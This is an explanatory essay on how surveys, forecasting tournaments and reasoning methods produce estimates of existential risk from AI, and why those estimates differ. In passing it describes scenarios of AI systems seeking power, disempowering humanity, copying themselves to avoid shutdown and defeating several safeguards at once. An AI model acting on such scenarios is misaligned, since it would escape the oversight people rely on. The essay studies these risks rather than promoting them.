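People round their estimates and rarely answer 4% or 11%. Rounding matters most at the bottom of the scale. Rounding 47% to 50% changes the estimate by about a sixteenth, but someone who thinks the risk is 0.3% and rounds to a whole number must write either 1%, which is more than three times too high, or 0%, which means the event is impossible.

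Rounding also makes medians jump. In the survey of AI researchers, every median for extinction was either 5% or 10%. If many people answer exactly 5% and many others exactly 10%, the median can double when a few people switch from 5% to 10%. The mean was only a fifth higher with the question about control, and that is probably a better measure of how much the wording mattered. A cluster at 10% also means that far fewer people may be "above 10%" than at "10% or more". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same result.

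Analysts must decide whether to keep, drop or replace exact zeros, such as the six that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI. Dropping them raises the group's average, because it removes only people who thought the risk was low. Replacing them with a small number requires the analyst to invent a nonzero probability for someone who answered zero.

When answers must add up to 100%, a respondent can't raise one without lowering another. This catches some inconsistencies, but it can also suggest an answer. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity for each AI risk. An expert who had no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, giving the worst level, catastrophe, 20%. The experts' mean estimate for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. That doesn't show that they guessed, and their estimates varied across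 risks. But if the scale had included two more levels below "negligible", an even spread would have given catastrophe 14%, without any change in beliefs about AI.

### How far the effect reaches experts

There is good evidence that wording can double AI researchers' median estimate, that asking about dates in a different way can halve the wait they expect, and that extra options at the low end of a scale reduce forensic clinicians' estimates. Researchers have not measured how specialists respond to the "1 in X" format with examples, which moved the public's answers by a factor of 600,000. As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried it on superforecasters or domain experts, though Karger said that it might.

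An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on its announcement, expected the effect to be weaker in both groups because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar argument about AI researchers. They add that those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers and so seem unlikely to switch to tiny ones. The tournament forecasts offer some support. Superforecasters and experts both put the risk from natural causes at about 0.004%, so the percentage format did not keep them above 1%.

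But an effect weaker than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' median for AI extinction tenfold and the AI experts' a hundredfold, the results would be 0.038% and 0.03%, and the gap between the groups would nearly vanish. If it lowered both medians a hundredfold, the ratio between them would stay the same, but a government might reasonably view the risk differently. Since both groups used the same format in the tournament, format can explain the gap between them only if it affects one group more than the other.

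### Three ways to average

Once the answers are in, the organisers have to combine them. There are three common methods:

- The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size.
- The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The analyst multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root. If the result is *g*, the combined probability is *g*/(1 + *g*).

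Suppose five forecasters estimate the probability of two threats:

| Threat | The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| B | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% | 1.1% | 1% | 1% |

The forecasters' odds for A are roughly 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³, and its fifth root is 0.00257, which converts to a probability of 0.26%. A is about eleven times as likely as B by the mean, but B is ten times as likely as A by the median and about four times as likely by the geometric mean of odds. The choice of method makes almost no difference to the estimate for B, because the forecasters nearly agree on it.

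The mean has a simple justification in betting terms. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two bags, one with 2% red balls and the other with 50%, and then draws a ball from the chosen bag, the chance of red is 26%, the mean of the two. A funder who thinks one of the five forecasters is right about A, but has no idea which, is in the same position and should act on 12%.

The forecaster who answered 50% accounts for five-sixths of that 12%. If that person misread the question and the answer were excluded, the mean would fall to 2.5%. Forecasters at the low end have almost no effect on the mean, which stays at 12% whether the lowest answer is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 billion.

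The median limits the effect of a few careless or mischievous answers and still works when some answers are zero, so it is a sensible default for describing typical opinion. But it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. A's median would still be 0.1% if the two most worried forecasters had answered 0.2%. The median can also be unstable when a group has split into two camps. If a sixth forecaster joined and gave A a 10% chance, the median would rise from 0.1% to about 5%, halfway between 0.1% and 10%.

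The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and gives a tenfold difference between small probabilities the same weight wherever it occurs, which suits a subject where opinions differ by orders of magnitude. It works best when forecasters have seen much the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also ensures that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%, which the geometric mean of probabilities does not. If one forecaster gives an event 1% and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean of probabilities is about 10% for both outcomes, while the geometric mean of odds gives 50% for each.

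The geometric mean is weakest when some estimates are very low, which is where people's numbers are least reliable. A single zero reduces the result to zero. If A's most sceptical forecaster had answered 0.000001% instead of 0.001%, the result would have fallen from 0.26% to about 0.06%, although few people could explain the difference between those two beliefs. The geometric mean also gives 12.5% in the case of the two bags, where the right answer is 26%. So the choice between the mean and the geometric mean depends partly on why forecasters disagree. The mean is better if they hold rival theories and one of them is right, but the geometric mean has the stronger case if they are all making noisy estimates of the same quantity.

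Published figures often mix these methods, and most of the apparent disagreement between two groups of AI specialists comes from comparing a mean with a median. The AI researchers' mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances is 16.2%, more than five times the 3% median of the tournament's AI experts for extinction by 2100. The AI researchers' median is only 5%, and their question was broader and had no deadline.

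Using means instead of medians could change which threat the superforecasters rank first. Their median forecasts give nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing 10% of humanity by 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. But among all tournament participants, the highest estimates of extinction risk were far higher for AI than for nuclear war. If the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe follow the same pattern, using means would raise the figure for AI more than the figure for nuclear weapons, and might put AI first. Checking this would require the individual forecasts.

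## Who is asked and who answers

Whichever average the organisers choose describes only the people who answered. Those people entered a field such as AI research or competitive forecasting, received an invitation from an organiser, replied, and stayed to the end. If people who worry about a threat are more likely to do all this, the published estimate will be higher than the estimate for everyone who might have taken part.

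Modest selection effects multiply when they occur at several stages. Suppose that 10% of scientists consider a threat grave, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that these worried scientists are three times as likely as others to specialise in the threat, that worried specialists are twice as likely as other specialists to be invited onto a panel, and that worried invitees are twice as likely as other invitees to reply. The odds among those who reply are then 12 to 9, so 57% of the panel, including its median member, considers the threat grave even though nobody has changed their mind.

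### Recruits and dropouts in the 2022 tournament

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had qualified by their past accuracy. The experts typically worked on the threats at university departments, research laboratories or think tanks (Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Their work gave them a closer view of the evidence, but a group chosen this way tends to leave out people who looked into AI or biological weapons, decided the danger was slight and went to work on something else.

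Participants needed dozens of hours to finish. A commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. If those rates apply to the final sample, about 163 experts and 110 superforecasters started, and the experts' share of participants fell from 60% to 47%.

Because the AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude, from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, dropout on this scale could have moved their median of 3% substantially in either direction. If 60% of those who put the risk above 3% stayed, but only 40% of those who put it lower, dropout would roughly match the reported figure, and the median among the AI experts who started would have been about 1.8%. The gap with the superforecasters would then shrink from eightfold to less than fivefold. If those rates were reversed, so that the more worried experts were likelier to leave, the starting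 median would have been about 5.6%. Comparing the first-stage forecasts of those who left and those who stayed would show which is closer to the truth.

### Who replies to a survey of AI researchers

Most AI researchers invited to take part in surveys don't respond. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses for their October 2023 survey and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. That is normal for a large survey of specialists, but the sample can still be biased. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and such people were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the true share in the field would be 25%.

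The organisers described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people would not join because of their views on extinction. They also offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, a random group offered the money had replied at a substantially higher rate than a random group that was not. Payment should help to bring in people who have no strong feelings about the subject.

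They also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, women 66%, researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. These differences in response rate would matter only if the groups held different views, and they mostly did not. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would, if anything, raise the overall estimate slightly.

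Grace and colleagues found no evidence of strong participation bias. But public records don't contain people's opinions on extinction, and two researchers with the same employer and the same number of citations can differ a thousandfold on AI risk. The invitations also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what the questions would be about. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which is somewhat reassuring because it shows that committed campaigners did not dominate the sample.

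About 95% of the AI authors who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Bias in their figures would therefore come mostly from who opened the survey, while in the tournament it could also come from who stayed.

The choice of conferences seems to have mattered little. The 2022 survey covered two venues and the 2023 survey six, but in 2023 respondents from the original two held views very similar to those of the other respondents. The effect of who chooses to enter AI research is harder to assess. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that it could bias estimates either way. Researchers may see technical difficulties that outsiders miss, which would raise their estimates. But people who expect AI to end in disaster have a reason not to build it, and their absence would lower the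 field's average.

### From 5% to 50%

Much higher estimates come from groups that gathered because of their interest in the danger.

| Population | Date | Question | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from future AI advances, with no deadline | 1,321 | 5% |
| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% |
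| Audience at a Harvard book talk, beforehand (Kestin and Soares) | March 2026 | As for the AI authors, but assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | In the 40–60% band |

The Summit on Existential Security is a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in work on existential risk and AI safety. Before the event, its organisers asked attendees for a single probability covering both extinction and disempowerment, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question named no cause, so respondents could include nuclear war or a pandemic, though the median is often read as an estimate for AI. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

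At Harvard, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised counterarguments. The table covers the 89 people who answered both before and after the event. People who choose to attend a talk with that title probably take the idea seriously already. They were also told to assume that AI development would be unimpeded, so their answers exclude the possibility that governments would intervene to prevent a catastrophe.

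Wording and date therefore account for some of the tenfold difference between the AI authors and the Harvard audience. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, and AI authors asked today might give a higher figure. But their median answer to this question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in between, so progress in AI does not automatically raise the median.

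Pollsters have put one question to several groups in identical words, which allows a cleaner comparison. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At their own talk, 93% of the audience agreed before it began. The surveys are up to three years apart, but in the two closest in time, the undergraduates were about 30 percentage points less likely to agree than the voters asked a year earlier. The choice of population can evidently determine whether a poll finds agreement from a minority or a large majority.

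Two polls from the autumn of 2026 resemble those in the table but measured something else. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may still want a slowdown, and one who puts it at 20% may think it would only help a less careful rival.

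The result is more comparable to that of another 2023 question, in which Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may have moved sharply towards caution since then, but the later survey asked a different question, about "slowing or stopping frontier development", and may have reached different researchers.

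The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls economists. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), published in September, Duncan Weldon mentions the probability of extinction but sets it aside to discuss the danger that a boom in AI investment poses to the economy. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, a panel of experts also considers whether the industry is concentrating economic risk. An economist could be very worried about overvalued shares and still think human extinction impossible, so these answers don't show where between 5% and 50% economists would put the probability of extinction.

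### Does knowledge cause concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether the more worried among 111 AI specialists also knew more about the subject. If so, studying it might make the others worry too. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

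Field measured concern by agreement with nine statements rather than by probability estimates. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that experts overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

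The two camps overlap more than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Field then asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) The less familiar people were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that the risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those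 familiar with it, 15% thought humans could always turn off a bad AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

The correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Even that may come largely from the safety researchers, who averaged 1.57 on the five-point scale for whether the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If the safety researchers were also nearly two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among the other 90% of respondents. Calculating the correlation for academics and engineers alone would test this.

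Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the association could run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. People could also pick up both the terms and the opinion from friends and colleagues. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with technical machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue, with about as much justification, that concern comes from not knowing how the systems work.

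The larger survey of AI authors has the same ambiguity. Those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that people may have thought more about these effects because they were already concerned. The gap is much larger in another of their tables, where 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. But they also report a median of 5% for such outcomes in the group that had thought more. At most half of that group can then have answered above 10%, so the 71% can't be right if the median is.

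Experiments should be more informative, because the organisers control who learns what. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this stage. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether years of study would change someone's mind.

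At Harvard, an hour of talk and discussion moved people further, raising the median from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
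| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The arguments persuaded many newcomers, at least in the short term, but this does not show that better-informed people are more worried. Before the talk, familiarity did not correlate significantly with the audience's estimates, and afterwards the most familiar people gave lower estimates than the newcomers. No comparison group heard a sceptic speak for an hour, and respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The lack of a correlation beforehand is also hard to interpret, because people who had heard little about AI risk and cared little about it presumably did not attend.

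Ignorance of the experts' arguments is an even less convincing explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates. The superforecasters had certainly encountered those arguments during their months in the tournament, though they may have misjudged them.

### Worry about AI and worry about asteroids

Clancy, a research fellow at the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks the experts in the tournament were probably too pessimistic in general. He sorted participants by how much they worried about AI and compared their forecasts of the chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The most worried third put the chance at 0.14%, 14 times the 0.01% forecast by the least worried third.

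Clancy accepts that people who fear AI have good reason to fear engineered pandemics too, since AI may make biological weapons easier to develop, but AI has no such link to asteroids. He concludes that either the experts are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and he finds the first more likely. An overly pessimistic person might well choose to study catastrophic risk and become an expert in it, and the work would not necessarily correct their pessimism. Clancy sees no reason why overly optimistic people would enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them, because their optimism would lower their scores.

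Forecasting tournaments may not reliably correct optimism about rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 50 independent events whose true chance is 1%. There is a 60% chance that none happens, in which case the forecaster will score slightly better than a rival who gave the correct 1% every time. Forecasters who are too optimistic about elections or inflation tend to lose points in tournaments, but someone could be well calibrated on those questions and still underestimate the risk of events that almost never occur.

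The correlation may also be reasonable. Clancy's question was about deaths, which depend on how societies respond as well as on the disaster itself. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 0.2% chance of a huge eruption or impact by 2100. One thinks that harvests would fail, trade would stop and governments would collapse, and gives a 70% chance that more than 10% of humanity would die. The other expects food reserves and international help to prevent this, and gives a 5% chance. Their overall estimates of a disaster that deadly are then 0.14% and 0.01%, the same as those of Clancy's two groups, even though they agree on the chance of an eruption or impact. Karger's suggestion that people differ in how fragile they think the world is could therefore explain the link with asteroids too.

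Participants' habits with numbers could produce the same pattern, even without any difference in how optimistic or pessimistic they are. Someone who rarely writes anything below 0.1% will give fairly high estimates for every unlikely disaster, while someone comfortable with 0.0001% will give low ones.

Organisers could tell these explanations apart by asking separately how likely an event is and how many people it would kill. If people who worry about AI also overestimate how often large asteroids strike, the error comes from their pessimism or their use of numbers. If they give the accepted frequency but expect far more deaths than others do, the disagreement is about how well societies cope, and neither side is obviously biased.

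### How much of the gap selection could explain

A rough calculation suggests that general pessimism explains at most a small part of the disagreement about AI. The middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI spanned a factor of 390,000. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, typical estimates from the most and least worried thirds of participants differ by a factor of about 2,000. The same two groups differ by a factor of 14 on natural disasters, a subject unrelated to AI. In orders of magnitude, that gap is about a third as large as their gap on AI. If general pessimism made up the same share of the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters, it would account for a factor of two and leave a factor of four.

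The two groups' forecasts for other threats allow a partial check. Their median forecasts for extinction from natural causes were nearly equal, which shows no sign of a twofold bias. But Clancy reports that the experts put the chance of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 8.14%, while the superforecasters put it at 3.62%. For an engineered pathogen, the figures were 10.25% and 4%. The experts' estimates were a little over twice as high in both cases. That could be pessimism, but people who study infectious disease may also know of dangers that others overlook.

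Selection can also be specific to one threat. People who fear AI but not asteroids may go into AI safety, and comparing their forecasts for natural disasters would not reveal this. The best available check is the survey of AI authors, most of whom do not work on catastrophic risk. Their median estimate of 5% was no lower than the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, though they were asked a broader question. This makes it unlikely that people who chose their careers out of fear of extinction account for most of the eightfold gap, unless worried researchers were also far more likely to answer the survey.

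At the Summit on Existential Security, selection probably had a much larger effect. Nobody knows how many equally well-informed people would have answered 2% but did not want to attend. The attendees' median is good evidence of what people who run organisations in this field believe, but poor evidence of what a randomly chosen scientist would believe after learning what the attendees know.

No study has isolated the effect of selection, because researchers have generally measured people's beliefs after those people chose their field. By then, an AI safety researcher differs from a superforecaster in knowledge, friends, employer, temperament and original opinion. Organisers can't randomly assign people to ten years of work on AI risk, but they could ask a large group of students for their estimates before any specialise, and again several years later. If the future safety researchers' first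 estimates were already eight times as high as their classmates', selection would explain the gap. If the two groups started with similar estimates and diverged later, the cause would be something the researchers learned or absorbed in the field.

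## Base rates, chains of steps and expectations about AI

Two forecasters can agree on every known fact about AI and still give very different probabilities of extinction. Nobody has yet lived alongside machines more capable than humans at everything, so each forecaster has to decide which past events resemble that situation. Forecasters call the chosen cases a reference class and the frequency of the outcome being forecast within that class a base rate.

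### Choosing the past cases

The longest record available is the survival of *Homo sapiens* for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession can estimate the probability of extinction from this record without treating extinction as impossible, as using the observed frequency of zero would. If an event has happened s times in n trials, and every possible frequency seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no extinctions in 3,000 centuries, the rule gives 1/3,002, or about 0.03% per century.

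Even in this simple case, the result depends on the starting date. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives 20,000 centuries and an estimate of 0.005%, close to the 0.004% that both groups in the 2022 tournament gave for natural causes.

The rule gives a much higher risk when the record is short. Applied year by year, it puts the chance of extinction within the next m years, after n years of survival, at m/(n + m + 1). Humanity has survived for 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, so for the 74 years to 2100 the rule gives 74/156, or 47%. Using the full 300,000 years gives 0.025%, although neither record contains an extinction. The 47% comes mostly from the starting assumption that a yearly risk of 50% is as plausible as one of 1 in a million, and 81 years are too few to correct it. For machines more capable than humans, n is zero, so the rule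 gives 50% for the first year, which only repeats the starting assumption.

Forecasters therefore look for similar cases elsewhere. The next table applies the rule to four classes. Only the first count is real, and the others are invented to show the method.

| Reference class | Cases | Cases ending in extinction | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
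| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Predictions that humanity was about to end | 500 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | 5 | 5 | 86% |

All of these classes, or similar ones, came up in a 2023 debate between people who disagreed about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that sceptics compared AI with earlier technologies, which took longer to spread than enthusiasts expected. One sceptic mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Participants worried about AI preferred to compare it with the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.

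The estimate for technologies depends on how many count as major. It would be 4.5% with 20 inventions on the list and 0.1% with 1,000. The list of extinction prophecies has a worse problem, which is that it can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to add one that came true. Predictions of lesser disasters, some of which did come true, would be a fairer comparison.

The base rate from the displacement class depends just as much on which species are included. All other human species are gone, and so are many large mammals, but mice are doing well. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Chimpanzees also couldn't influence how humans evolved, whereas humans can control much of how they build AI. Carlsmith still thinks that creating agents far more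 intelligent than people requires great caution, but the comparison doesn't provide a probability.

A forecaster can combine several classes by weighting them. Giving the displacement class a weight of 1%, and human survival the other 99%, produces a forecast of about 0.9%. Raising the displacement class's weight to 25% produces about 21%. Since the other classes all give low numbers, the forecast depends almost entirely on how much weight the displacement class gets. One worried participant in the 2023 debate lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

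### Why asteroids are easier

Asteroids and supervolcanoes leave physical records that don't depend on human survival. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon and Earth and track the asteroids still in orbit. Geologists can date layers of ash. Small impacts and eruptions are common enough to show how quickly frequency falls as size increases, which gives some idea of how rare the largest are. The causes also change very slowly, so a rate measured over millions of years should still hold in this century.

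AI has none of these advantages. Its abilities change from year to year, and people respond to each change. There have been accidents and crimes involving AI, but nobody knows whether they are smaller versions of an extinction event, in the way that a small asteroid impact is a smaller version of a large one.

The record of human survival has a further weakness, known as observer selection. Anyone alive to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was. If the risk of extinction were 0.03% per century, the chance of surviving 3,000 centuries would be about 40%. At 1% per century, it would be less than one in a trillion. Humanity's survival would normally rule out the higher figure. The objection is that observers would find a record of survival in either case, so they can't use it to tell which figure is right.

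Humanity's survival for 3,000 centuries is evidence that the risk of extinction has been low, even though only a surviving species could observe such a record. If the risk were 1% per century, fewer than one in a hundred species like ours would last even 500 centuries, so most observers would find themselves early in their species' history. How strong this evidence is depends on disputed assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. The Moon's craters help in estimating the risk from impacts because they would look the same whether or not humans had survived. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because nearly all of those centuries passed before anyone had built a computer.

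### Carlsmith's six steps

Someone who finds no convincing reference class can instead break the danger into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this for the danger that AI systems with the wrong objectives would seek power and permanently take it from humans by 2070. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

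| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
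| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable", and by May 2022, about a year after making it public, he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to several steps can produce an increase that large, since raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value doubles the total.

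Small differences at each step can also produce a gap like the one between experts and superforecasters. If one person adds ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities and another subtracts ten, their overall probabilities are 12% and 1.8%. The two would seem to broadly agree if they discussed any one step, yet their results differ nearly sevenfold, which is close to the tournament's eightfold gap on extinction from AI.

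More generally, six steps at 50% each give a total probability of 1.6%, while six at 90% give 53%. The total also depends on the number of steps, which is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's and includes one that his list lacks, that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are still in training. If an analyst adds a step like this at 70% without raising any of the others, 5.1% becomes 3.6%. If the new step was already part of an old one, the total should stay the same, but the analyst has to notice the overlap and raise the old step's probability to compensate.

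### When multiplying misleads

Many people who worry about AI think that long chains of steps make the risk look too low. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher, which is easy to forget when estimating each step. People also avoid extreme answers. If someone gives 80% to each of six steps that are nearly certain, the total falls to 26%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith says that his is not the only version of the worry, so even a perfect estimate of it would leave out other dangers from AI.

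The reply is that the multiplication itself is sound, because the probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, whether or not the two are related. Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities at every step, so any error comes from the numbers people supply. If people estimate the whole story at once, the outcome still depends on the same steps. That approach also has its own bias, because people can judge a vivid story more likely than the more general event that includes it, as the AI researchers who were asked about loss of control apparently did.

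Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can produce a high estimate of risk as well as a low one. In the 2023 debate, a worried participant with the alias Teshi said that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, which gives a low risk. Teshi and others instead list what must go right for humanity to survive, so multiplying gives a low chance of survival. With six steps at 50% each, the risk of catastrophe is 1.6% by the first method and 98.4% by the second. Even if each of six safety steps has a 90% chance of success, the risk by the second method is 47%.

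The two styles can't both be right about the same danger, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Anyone who gets 5% from one list and 47% from the other should revise some of the numbers. The useful question is whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe or several must happen together.

Most realistic cases combine the two. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is about 40%, and one release is enough to create the danger. Suppose three safeguards stand between a release and catastrophe, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.8% of cases, and the total risk is about 0.3%. If they always fail together, perhaps because the AI system can get past all of them in the same way, the total risk is about 8%. Two people could therefore agree on every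 individual probability and still reach totals that differ 25-fold, because one thinks the safeguards fail independently and the other thinks they always fail together.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

Karger and colleagues found that neither side changed the other's views much in the 2022 tournament. To find out why, the tournament's organisers held a follow-up debate in 2023 with 22 people from opposite ends of the range, using a format researchers call adversarial collaboration. The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

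The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Existential catastrophe here meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, an AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count, although Carlsmith would probably have counted it.

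The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading and question sessions with AI risk specialists. Everyone debated in an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. In each call, both participants had to summarise the other's views. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
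|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the growing political response to AI, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, the median rose slightly while the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the figures do not clearly show that they became more worried.

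The groups also estimated the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but the groups clearly disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

### Which answers would narrow the gap

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might bring the two sides closer together. For each of the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk from AI if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much the answer should reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

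The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the median pair's expected reduction in disagreement as a share of the largest possible reduction. A negative number means the pair would end up disagreeing more.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk if yes, if no | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% | 5.4% |
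| AI can assemble a complex model car | 20%, 5% | 25%, 20% | 0.2%, 0.12% | 2.8% |
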